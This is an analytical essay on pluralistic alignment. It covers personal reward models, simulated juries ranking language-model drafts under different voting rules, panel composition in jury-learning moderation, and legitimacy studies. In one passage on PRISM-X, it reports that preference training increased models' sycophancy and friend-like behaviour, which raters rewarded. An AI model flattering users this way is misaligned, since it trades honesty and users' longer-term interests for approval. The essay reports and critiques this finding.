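A ten-point gain from about four comparisons is surprisingly large. Accuracy was also 71.0% for raters in the training data. On the Reddit summaries, the shared model nearly caught up once it had more data.

Four comparisons still leave a person's weights very uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises the low-rank methods for reducing each person to a single best guess, with no measure of its reliability. On a jury, someone who supplied four comparisons would get the same full vote as someone who supplied forty. Redrawing the panel doesn't show how this uncertainty affects the verdict, but a developer could test it by repeatedly drawing each juror's weights from their plausible range and counting how often the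 verdict changes.

The shared functions have to be learned from data that records who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues adapted an ordinary reward model to new simulated raters by refitting only its last layer on ten comparisons from each rater. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged, while functions learned with rater identities predicted about 70% of choices.

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With $m$ raters who each supply $n$ comparisons, its main term is proportional to

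$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average error varies across raters. Collecting more comparisons per person shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ part. On a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is tightest with 10,000 people who make one comparison each. But recruiting that many people is expensive, and anyone who will serve as a juror has to make more than one comparison.

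### What real users thought of personalised answers

Accurate predictions are useful only if they lead to answers that people like. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to compare 15 pairs of answers. They fitted weights to each volunteer's choices and used them to personalise answers by GPT-4o, then a leading model. On 15 further prompts, the volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The study didn't include answers tailored to the average volunteer, which might have been preferred nearly as often.

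In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made almost that comparison in a larger experiment, bringing back 530 of the PRISM raters after two years. They had trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled comparisons and another with a learned embedding for each person. The embeddings were built from shared components, much like the low-rank weights. Each rater chatted with both models, the unmodified model, and a model whose prompt described that rater, without knowing which was which.

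| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled comparisons | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group's preferences. Taking the individual into account added about 1.5 points on the 100-point rating scale.

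This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that personal reward models capture deep differences between people, but it doesn't rule out juries. Each participant judged answers to their own prompts, so the pooled model could learn which answers suit the people who tend to ask a certain kind of question. A jury matters when people want different answers to the same question, and PRISM-X didn't test that.

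Participants tended to prefer longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Simulated jurors trained on everyday chatbot comparisons may therefore differ mostly in how much they like long or friendly answers. Reserving jury seats by religion or politics would then change the tone of the chatbot's answers more than their moral content.

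### A jury that ranks the drafts

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a three-stage system that combines low-rank reward models with a jury and a procedure for replacing jurors.

1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and learns the shared functions and each person's weights.
2. When a user asks a question, the language model writes a varied set of candidate answers. The reward model of each seated juror ranks all of them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
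3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits their weights, keeps the functions fixed, and adds them to the pool of possible jurors.

Unlike Bose and colleagues, Freedman allows negative weights, so one juror can dislike a quality that another juror values.

Gordon and colleagues averaged their jurors' scores, but averaging has an odd consequence here. Because the scores are weighted sums, the average score of a jury $J$ is

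$$\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{n \in J} \sum_k w_{nk}\,\phi_k(x,y) = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\bar{w}_k$ is the jurors' average weight on function $k$. Thirty jurors who average their scores choose exactly what one imaginary juror with average weights would choose, even if nobody on the panel holds such views. People with large weights also pull that average further, although large weights may only mean that they answered more consistently.

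Rankings avoid both problems, since doubling all of a juror's weights leaves the ranking unchanged. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse a juror finds the second answer than the first. Different voting rules can also pick different winners from the same rankings, and Freedman compared four of these rules.

- **Plurality** picks the answer with the most first places.
- **Borda count** gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it on each ballot.
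- **Instant runoff** repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice.
- **Copeland's method** picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

### Jurors from three centuries

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the past because there is no preference data from the future. The shared functions were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set these by hand instead of learning them. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and two separate instances of it rated every answer from −2 to 2 on each concern.

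The simulated raters came from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with two camps in each century. Freedman chose each camp's average weights, and individual raters varied around them. Traditionalists made up 75% of the 16th-century group, with average weights of 1.2 on authority and −1.0 on equality. Progressives made up 70% of the 21st-century group, with average weights of −0.4 on authority and 1.2 on equality.

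Each simulated rater made 20 comparisons, with random errors, on questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy. Freedman fitted weights to these choices and tested them on other questions. The fitted weights ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true weights, depending on the century.

Juries of 30 then voted on ten candidate answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. A jury's members came either from one century or in equal numbers from all three. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under each rule. That winner was the same under all four rules in 7 of 9 cases for single-century juries and in 1 of 3 for mixed juries.

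### A question that split the voting rules

One of the questions was "Should women have the same legal and political rights as men?" The mixed jury's most frequent winner under plurality and instant runoff was an answer rejecting equal rights on the grounds that heaven set man over woman. Under Borda and Copeland, it was an answer in favor of gradually extending the vote to women on the grounds that they had earned it through war work. The 21st-century jury chose unconditional equality under every rule.

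The camps' weights show how this happened. The scores below come from multiplying each camp's average weights by the ratings of the three answers.

| Camp | Average number of jurors out of 30 | Refusal | Gradual extension | Unconditional equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalists | 7.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| 16th-century reformists | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| 20th-century traditionalists | 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
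| 20th-century liberals | 5 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 21st-century progressives | 7 | −3.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 21st-century conservatives | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.7 |

None of the camps ranks gradual extension last of the three. Refusal has many firm supporters, but liberals and progressives rank it last. An invented set of 30 ballots with this pattern produces the same split.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
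|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Refusal | Gradual | Equality |
| 10 | Equality | Gradual | Refusal |
| 3 | Gradual | Refusal | Equality |
| 3 | Gradual | Equality | Refusal |

Refusal wins under plurality, with 14 first places. It also wins under instant runoff, which removes gradual extension, with six first places, and then has refusal beating equality 17 to 13. Gradual extension wins under Borda, with 36 points to refusal's 31 and equality's 23. It also wins under Copeland, because it beats refusal 16 to 14 and equality 20 to 10.

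So the choice between the two answers depends on whether a broadly acceptable compromise should beat the largest group's favourite. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. In Freedman's experiment, the most frequent winner on this question won in only 55% to 67% of the 200 mixed juries, depending on the rule, so a single jury of 30 would often have chosen a different answer.

Language models tend to write several versions of the same answer, and these near-duplicates can also change the result. Suppose the candidates include two copies of refusal, and every juror ranks the original just above them. Refusal then wins the Borda count by 91 points to 68, although no juror has changed their opinion. If refusal's 14 supporters instead split their first-place votes evenly among the three versions, equality wins under plurality with 10 votes. Refusal still wins under instant runoff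 in both cases. Freedman made instant runoff the main rule for this reason, and deliberately included near-duplicates among the answers.

### What the simulated raters can show

Freedman acknowledges that the winning answers in the single-century juries largely follow from how the jurors were defined, so they are not evidence about history. For example, Freedman gave 16th-century traditionalists a strong preference for authority, so they were bound to choose answers that appeal to it. Three questions are also too few to estimate how often the voting rule matters.

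Simulation is useful for checking the method because the researcher knows every rater's true weights. The experiment shows that 20 comparisons can recover a ranking fairly well if people judge by six fixed concerns and make errors of the assumed kind. It doesn't test whether real people judge that way. It also leaves out the hardest part of the proposal, which is to learn the shared functions from one generation and find that they still describe the next. The experiment used the same six functions to simulate all the raters and to fit them.

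Having a language model play the raters wouldn't solve this. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, given that person's profile. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall order of the four models almost perfectly. But when it ranked the real participants' conversations, it picked the person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do better. Still, a jury depends on its individual members, and accurate overall results are weak evidence that simulated individuals resemble real ones.

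### Keeping the jury up to date

Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury to track a changing population. In every period, the developer recruits $N$ new jurors and removes those recruited $\omega$ or more periods ago, along with their data.

Freedman proved a limit on how far such a jury can lag behind. Since only the direction of a juror's weights affects the ranking, each person's outlook becomes an arrow of length 1, and opposite outlooks are 2 apart. The distance between a jury and the population, $W_1$, is the smallest average distance that outlooks would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per period, then

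$$W_1(\hat\mu_t,\mu_t) \le \underbrace{\frac{1}{\omega N}\sum_{s,n}\lVert \hat u_{s,n}-u_{s,n}\rVert}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{W_1(\tilde\mu_t,\bar\mu_t)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{(\omega-1)\delta}{2}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

On the left, $\hat\mu_t$ is the jury as the model represents it and $\mu_t$ is the current population. The estimation term is the average difference between the jurors' fitted outlooks, $\hat u_{s,n}$, and their true outlooks, $u_{s,n}$. The sampling term is the distance between the jurors' true outlooks, $\tilde\mu_t$, and those of the populations they came from, $\bar\mu_t$. Staleness arises because some jurors joined when the population was different.

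With a window of five periods and a drift of 0.05 per period, the staleness term is $(5-1) \times 0.05 / 2 = 0.1$. The newest jurors are up to date, and the older groups lag by at most 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so the average lag over all five groups is at most 0.1. If everyone's outlook had turned in the same direction, a lag of 0.1 would be a turn of about six degrees.

A window of one period has no staleness but only a fifth of the jurors, which is a poor trade if values change slowly, because sampling error falls very slowly as the jury grows. At the rate Freedman expects for six functions, halving the sampling error takes more than 32 times as many jurors. For a jury of a few dozen, the error may well be larger than 0.1.

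Evidence on how quickly preferences about chatbots change is limited. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of good AI behaviour that each had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Daily chatbot use in the group had risen from 5% to 32% over the same period. However, people easily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. The findings also may not apply to attitudes to marriage or religion.

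The bound measures change only along the shared functions. If people start to care about something that none of the functions measures, such as the treatment of animals, new jurors' weights can't reflect it, and the calculated lag could be small even though the jury misses the most important change. A developer could check whether the old functions predict new recruits' choices less accurately than earlier recruits' choices, and learn new functions if so. The bound also applies to outlooks rather than verdicts, and even a small lag can change the winner when two answers are nearly tied.

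### Choosing an answer or training on the verdict

A panel's rankings can be used to choose an answer each time someone asks a question, or to train the language model to write answers the panel would choose.

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of selection with real raters' records. Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, but a note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, none qualifies. De and colleagues had a language model combine the existing notes on a post into 100 candidate notes. Their model of individual raters, trained on 2.1 million ratings, then predicted how a random jury of real Community Notes raters would rate each candidate. The platform's formula combined the predicted ratings, and further checks removed biased or speculative candidates.

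On past posts, the predicted jury identified the note with the best real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing. The researchers then had 42 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compare the winning candidates with the best existing notes on 100 posts, and they preferred the new notes 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 people, the winning candidate beat a randomly chosen one 61.5% of the time. The 61.5% result is a better measure of the jury, because a summary of several notes might beat a single note even if the jury hadn't selected the summary. Some of the winning candidate's advantage over a random one may still come from the additional checks.

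The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind tool from 2024 that helps groups find common ground, gives the predictions a smaller role. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes it, a model of each member ranks 16 draft statements, and a voting rule called Schulze's method picks one. The machine produces four such winners, which the real members then rank. The members can therefore reject a poor prediction, but asking them takes too long for ordinary chatbot questions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that a different voting rule could deliberately amplify minority voices.

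Run-time selection lets the operator change the seats or the voting rule between questions. The operator can also save the rankings to check which answer another panel would have chosen. With low-rank models, extra jurors add almost no computation, because the shared functions score each draft once and each juror's ranking then takes only a few multiplications. Most of the computation goes into writing the drafts, and *Supernotes* needed 100 of them for every note shown.

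However, a jury can only choose among the drafts, so if all ten answers come from the same point of view, changing the jury makes very little difference. In a test with simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues scored up to 40 answers per prompt. The advantage of the personal model's choice over an ordinary reward model's grew with the number of answers.

Training the language model on the panel's verdicts teaches it to write a winning answer directly, so it no longer needs to generate extra drafts. But training also builds the panel's composition and voting rule into the model's weights. To give another group more seats, the developer has to compute new verdicts and train again. There is also no record of how the panel ranked a particular reply, because the panel is not used once training is over.

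Training also amplifies whatever traits the reward models score highly. In *PRISM-X*, training on preferences increased the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.63. Participants rewarded both traits, although these may not be good for them over time. A mixed jury offers little protection if nearly all its members enjoy flattery, or if an error in one of the shared functions skews all their ratings. Selection at run time favours the same traits, but only to the extent that the available drafts already show them.

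Bose and colleagues point to methods that train one language model for each shared function and combine the models at run time, in any proportions. If the panel changes after training, the developer could adjust the proportions. This works for a panel that averages scores, because such a panel amounts to one set of average weights, but it can't reproduce a vote over rankings.

Other reward models represent disagreement without identifying the jurors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) predicts an average and a spread for how much people like each answer. The model improved both run-time selection and training on datasets with split votes. A developer could use the spread to spot divisive answers but could not use it to give the people who objected more seats on the panel, a limitation of any pooled distribution.

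None of these experiments changed the composition of a jury of real raters and then asked the people who gained seats whether they preferred the new answers. PRISM-X has most of what such a test needs, including participants who have already returned once. Researchers could show them the answers that juries with different compositions chose for the same contested question, without revealing which jury chose each one.

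## Who composes the panel

Someone has to choose a panel's members before the panel can judge a comment or pick a chatbot's answer. Gordon and colleagues consider this the developer's responsibility, and they expected moderators of online communities to be the most likely users of their software. They recruited 18 moderators to see what panels they would compose.

### Eighteen moderators fill twelve seats

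Seventeen of the participants moderated on the chat service Discord, five on Reddit and two on the streaming site Twitch, with some overlap. All were between 18 and 34. Twelve were White, and the group included nine men, four women and four non-binary people. Each received $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes.

The survey described a fictional social network, YourPlatform, which was choosing between a standard classifier trained on majority labels and a jury algorithm. Each moderator saw one of five sets of sample comments from the toxicity data, then chose a gender, race and political affiliation for each of twelve jurors. The researchers analysed 16 panels, after excluding two from moderators who had misunderstood the option "Other".

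The implicit jury was 74% White. The moderators' panels had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve. That is well above the share of the US population that was Hispanic or not White in the 2020 census, which was about 42%.

The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large as in the implicit jury, mainly because the dataset has so few non-binary raters. If they made up 0.5% of the implicit jury, for example, just under two seats per panel would produce that ratio. The moderators' panels did not favor liberals or conservatives, whose shares stayed close to those in the data. Independents, whom the dataset oversampled, had a smaller share of seats.

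The researchers sorted the moderators' written explanations into themes. One person could mention several.

| Theme | Moderators (of 16) |
|---|---|
| **How they approached the panel** | |
| Diversity, equal representation or fairness | 13 |
| Priority for groups targeted in the sample comments | 10 |
| More seats for minority groups | 4 |
| Fewer seats for groups that might harm minorities | 1 |
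| **Why a group got more or less voice** | |
| Its experience or knowledge of the issues | 7 |
| Its marginalisation or history of harm | 6 |
| The sample comments targeted it | 4 |
| Whether it would probably see toxicity where other groups do | 3 |

Only the last reason concerns how a group will vote. Six moderators also expected the jury algorithm to label more comments toxic, so some had at least a rough idea of the verdicts they would get.

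### What the changed verdicts measure

Gordon and colleagues ran the 16 panels through their model and compared the verdicts with those of a standard classifier. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts changed, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across moderators. Most of the changes were on divisive comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when the verdict had changed, compared with 37.2% when it hadn't.

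The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the composition. The standard classifier was the model without information about raters, so the comparison changed the model as well as the panel. Two models will disagree about some comments near the cut-off even if both represent the same people. Running the jury network with the implicit jury's composition would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The pattern with divisive comments doesn't separate them either, because these comments tend to lie near the cut-off, where any change of model or panel can reverse the verdict.

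The results show that moderators like these sixteen choose panels very different from the implicit jury, but the sample is too small to show what moderators in general would choose. The participants also had nothing at stake, since none of them had to run a real community with the panel they composed. The survey form listed seven racial categories, which may have encouraged them to include most of the categories, and the average panel included 5.7.

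The form offered only three kinds of seat, all demographic. It left out religiousness and past experience of online abuse, which were stronger predictors of ratings in the toxicity data. A moderator who wanted jurors with first-hand experience of harassment had to use race or gender as a stand-in.

The biggest omission is that nobody asked the affected communities whether they preferred the new verdicts. Black users might welcome a panel with more Black jurors, or they might find that it removes posts they wanted to keep. Gordon and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary platform users and surveyed how legitimate people found the jury algorithm, but they put this work in a supplement and give no results from it in the paper itself.

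### Whether people accept a jury's decisions

Perceived legitimacy means that people accept an authority's right to decide, ideally even when they dislike a particular decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) measured it for juries of real users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed each of 93 US Facebook users four decisions about contested posts. Each decision was randomly attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users, and whether the post stayed up was also random. Participants then answered five questions on matters such as trust and fairness, which gave a score from 5 to 25.

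Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to score highest. Juries did not do measurably better than algorithms. Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it, since one step more agreement on the study's scale raised the score by about 1.9 points.

When participants compared the four directly, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial and 18% named the jury, while 36% named the jury as the least impartial. Yet 42% expressed some form of the view that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators.

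The descriptions were deliberately short, so participants judged "a jury" without being told how its members were chosen. *Essays on Content Moderation Interventions for Addressing Online Misinformation*, a dissertation, includes a nationally representative US survey that varied the size of hypothetical juries, their members' qualifications and whether they discussed the content. Expert juries again got higher ratings than lay juries and an algorithm, but changes to these features raised the lay juries' ratings, so such details seem to help.

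Neither study asked about predicted jurors. People might see such a panel as a jury, or as an algorithm called one. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest caution about surveys in which people call a panel fair, because they may mostly mean that they like its verdicts.

### Stakeholders who set each other's weights

The people with an interest in a decision can also decide the weights among themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers decided by hand where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh keeping volunteers' drives short against recipients' need.

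The researchers built 23 models of participants from four groups. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipient organisations, and a model learned how much weight that person gave to travel time, poverty, the date of the last donation and other factors. For each new donation, all the models rank the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

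All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. The researchers averaged the proposed weights and divided each group's votes equally among its members' models.

| Group | Models | Share if all models counted equally | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
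| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Food donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who gave weights put the staff highest, because they run the operation and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last. This was only loosely a negotiation, since only five people discussed the weights together and the rest gave theirs in interviews. Still, when people agree to count for less than others, they give the result a kind of support it would lack if a developer had chosen the weights.

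The people who eat the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The other participants were volunteers who had answered an email from the charity, and all but one of the participants were white. The charity had the most power over the process, sent the invitations, and received nearly half the votes.

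The outcome seems to have favoured poorer neighbourhoods anyway. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm sent about 20% of the donations to the less-served half of the recipient organisations, up from 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This shows that the algorithm improved on busy dispatchers, who tended to pick organisations they remembered. The researchers didn't report results for other weights, so we can't tell whether the negotiated weights were better than equal ones.

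Food rescue is also a favourable setting for the method, because all the groups wanted to feed people in need and their models shared the main principles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the method would work where opinions are polarised, as in content moderation. If two hostile groups knew that the weights would be the average of everyone's proposals, each could propose a weight of zero for the other.

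Choosing who takes part matters as much as the bargaining. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) recommends choosing the stakeholders for each decision by the urgency of their claim, its legitimacy and their power, in that order. By those criteria, the food charity's clients should have ranked near the top. Ranking power last is sensible, but whoever judges whose claim is urgent could still shape the outcome before any bargaining starts.

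*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises a more basic objection to building a policy out of individual choices. Using the assignment of students to schools as its example, it argues that such methods may hold back social and distributive justice. A parent can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to say that all of them should be better. Similarly, jurors can rate a comment as toxic, but they can't say that they would rather the platform warn the commenter than remove the comment.

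### When a model votes in a person's place

The food project is an example of virtual democracy, in which models of people's preferences predict how they would vote on decisions they have no time to consider. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) start from the ideal of asking every voter about every decision. The charity can't do this because a dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day, so a good prediction of each vote is the next best option.

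The argument is strongest when the voters have a real claim to decide and have approved their models. Participants in the food project saw how their learned model weighted each factor, compared the model with rules they had written, and picked one to represent them. Ten of 15 picked the learned model. One man rejected his, although it matched 90% of his answers to new questions and his own rules matched only 76%. He thought policy should follow principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

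His learned model was better by the usual measures, but he was entitled to decide what should represent him. A developer may not make that decision for him just because the model's prediction error is low. The raters in the toxicity data never had this choice.

A voting rule for virtual democracy has to tolerate prediction errors. Kahng and colleagues assume the model gets each voter's ranking slightly wrong, and that it confuses options close together in the ranking more often than options far apart. They prove that if the average Borda scores of two options differ by enough, the chance that the errors reverse their order is at most $\varepsilon^n$, where $n$ is the number of voters. $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger gap between the scores.

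They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Copeland's and Schulze's methods, lacks this protection. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank option A first and B second among ten options, while the other 40 rank B first and A last. A wins head-to-head, 60 to 40. Suppose also that the model swaps neighbouring options 20% of the time but never confuses the top of a ranking with the bottom. Twelve of A's 60 supporters then appear to prefer B, while none of B's supporters appear to prefer A, so B wins 52 to 48.

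The Borda count picks B with or without the errors, by 840 points to 540 on the true rankings. The result is stable, but the 60% of voters who put A first are unlikely to consider it a success. Stability under prediction error is a good reason to prefer a rule only if the result it gives on the true votes is acceptable. Borda's weakness with near-duplicate options matters less for food donations, where the options are separate organisations, than for a chatbot's drafts.

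The proof also assumes that prediction errors for different voters are independent. This is plausible when every participant has a separately trained model, as in the food project. It fails for jury learning, where all predictions share one text encoder.

### Other choosers and other rules

Letting **the developer** choose the panel is the simplest arrangement, and it makes clear who is responsible. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer can try out different panels and see their verdicts before settling on one. Gordon and colleagues describe a fictional founder, Saanvi, who tests a panel on her news-sharing site and finds that its decisions make more sense to her and her members. She means well, and later invites others to help choose. But a company under pressure from advertisers or a government could search in the same way for a panel that removes whatever they dislike, and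 then describe it as a diverse jury.

Developers seldom let others make such choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 papers on participatory AI, found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. Jury learning could easily limit users in the same way, letting them choose who fills the twelve seats while the company decides which comments the panel sees and what happens after its verdict.

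Moderators know what abuse looks like in their own community, and they are affected by the results. They also have favourites and grudges, and a moderator who is the subject of a user's complaint may have chosen the panel. Letting all users vote on the composition would spread this power, but the most active users would probably decide the outcome, and an organised group could join the forum just to vote.

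A community can limit all of these risks with a general rule for assigning panel seats. Suppose 75% of a gaming forum's users are men, and the forum has a problem with insults aimed at women. For one such insult, men's predicted scores average 0.8 and women's average 1.3. A comment counts as "toxic" if the panel's average is 1 or more.

| Rule for the twelve seats | Men | Women | Average score | Verdict |
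|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the forum's users | 9 | 3 | 0.93 | Not toxic |
| In proportion to the public | 6 | 6 | 1.05 | Toxic |
| Two thirds for the targeted group | 4 | 8 | 1.13 | Toxic |

**Allocating seats in proportion to users** represents the people who live under the rules, and outsiders can check the allocation if the platform publishes its membership. But it leaves out anyone the abuse has already driven away. If women left this forum because of the insults, the panel will have fewer women and be more likely to let the insults pass. A group can also gain seats by recruiting members or creating fake accounts.

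**Random selection from the public** gives everyone the same chance of a seat, so nobody can pick the jurors for their opinions. The organiser still decides which public to draw from, and the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Small panels also vary a lot. In the example, a draw from an evenly split public would seat fewer than five women about 19% of the time, and those panels would allow the insult. A developer who wants a random public panel has to recruit and question new people, because drawing at random from an existing dataset reproduces the implicit jury.

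The moderators in the 2022 study often favoured giving extra seats to people affected by the decision. Members of the targeted group bear the harm and may recognise insults that others miss. But removing a comment also affects the person who wrote it and readers who wanted to see it. Whoever defines "affected" therefore has a lot of power over the verdict, and groups have a reason to present themselves as the target.

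*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), a paper on AI systems built from many contributors' models, raises the possibility of weighting votes by how much each person contributed. This would reward participation, but it would also give the most votes to those with the most time, data or money, so it seems a poor rule for deciding what counts as an insult.

For a forum like the one above, a mixed panel is probably easiest to defend, with most seats filled by randomly chosen users and a few reserved for the groups that the forum's rules are meant to protect. The forum should set the number of seats of each kind before anybody sees the verdicts. This is only a partial safeguard, because people who know how the groups usually vote can predict much of the result.

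### How courts limit the choice of jurors

In US courts, the judge and the lawyers for both sides share the job of composing the jury. The court summons people from public lists, and the judge and lawyers can question them. Each side can ask the judge to dismiss someone for a stated reason, such as a personal connection to the case, and can dismiss a limited number of people without giving a reason (a peremptory challenge).

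Lawyers used these challenges to keep Black people off juries. At the trial of James Batson, a Black man in Kentucky, the prosecutor dismissed all four Black candidates, and an all-white jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not dismiss jurors because of their race. Later rulings extended the ban to defence lawyers, civil cases and dismissals based on gender.

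In a Batson challenge, one side in a trial points to facts that suggest the other side dismissed potential jurors for discriminatory reasons. The other side must then give a neutral reason for the dismissals, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. Gordon and colleagues suggest that publishing a panel's composition could let affected people make similar challenges about whom the panel leaves out.

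Courts have two sides with opposing interests and a neutral judge, while a platform that composes its own panel faces no opponent and rules on any complaint itself. A list of seats also doesn't show which raters the developer removed beforehand. In DICES-350, for example, the quality filter removed men far more often than women. Someone could raise that as the first step of a challenge, and the researchers could answer that the removed raters had done poor work, but nobody independent has the job of deciding whether that answer is good enough.

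Jury learning also differs from US law in how it fills seats. US courts try to draw candidates from a cross-section of the community, but a defendant has no right to a jury of any particular racial make-up, and judges don't reserve seats by race, which jury learning does. Courts also exclude people with a personal stake in a case, while a jury-learning rule that favours affected groups gives seats to people who may have one. The difference can be justified, since a moderation panel sets a standard for thousands of comments rather than trying one person for a crime, but a developer can't cite court practice to defend reserved seats.

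Real jurors also discuss the case and can change each other's minds. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method borrows only the group vote and the idea of selecting jurors from juries.

### Publishing the composition

Gordon and colleagues propose that any organisation using a jury-based classifier disclose the panel's composition to the people it affects. They also want it to offer a public version of the software so that anyone can try other panels and see which verdicts change. In their example, an activist whose posts an automated system keeps removing can't currently find out whether the people behind the training labels had different politics. If the panel were published, the activist could check this and argue for a different panel.

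The composition alone would not be enough for that argument. "Six women and six men" could describe people drawn from 50 raters or from 5,000, and the model might predict some of them badly. A useful disclosure would also state how many raters in the pool belong to each group, which raters the developer excluded and why, how large the prediction error is for each group, and who decided the panel's composition. Ideally, it would also list the panels the developer tried first, though outsiders would have trouble checking that list.

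Disclosure could help people who want to post abuse, because they could use the public software to find wording that the panel lets through. To protect raters' privacy, a public version could show only totals for each group instead of individual jurors' predicted votes, and even those totals would need a minimum group size.

Openness can also reduce trust. In the food project, Lee and colleagues showed participants the average model of each group. Most were pleased or reassured. But one volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her, and she trusted the charity less afterwards. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to build it. Her reaction is arguably an argument for openness, since the disagreement was real and she could now raise it with the staff.

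### No deployed example

No published account describes a working system that lets outsiders set or formally contest the composition of a predicted panel. The closest examples each lack an essential part of such a system.

- The food charity's stakeholders set the weights, but when Lee and colleagues published their results in 2019, they had tested the algorithm only on past donations. Use in the field was their next step.
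- *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests the food project's voting method as one way for contributors to govern a shared system. Its researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally, and write that they did not implement collective governance.
- ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* describes a pilot in which this European civil society organisation worked with Discord on involving outside groups in the design of safety tools, with a focus on teenagers. That is consultation about a product, and the account doesn't mention panels or seats.
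- The game League of Legends and the Chinese social network Weibo have used juries of users, as Pan and colleagues note, but those jurors cast their own votes.
- On X, eligible users can join Community Notes and rate proposed notes, but the company writes the formula that turns their ratings into a decision.

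## Whether choosing the panel only moves the weighting decision

Even if a platform let its users set the composition of a predicted panel, a sceptic could say that the question of how to weight the raters would remain, reworded as the question of who should sit on the panel. A panel, like a pool of ratings, gives some people more influence than others, and someone has to decide how much.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on serving people with conflicting values, supports the sceptic's premise. Even if a system represents people's differences accurately, its designers still have to choose between options such as weighting groups equally, weighting them by population, seeking consensus, or protecting the worst-off group. These options reflect different priorities, and better predictions don't help designers choose between them.

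### One seat out of twelve

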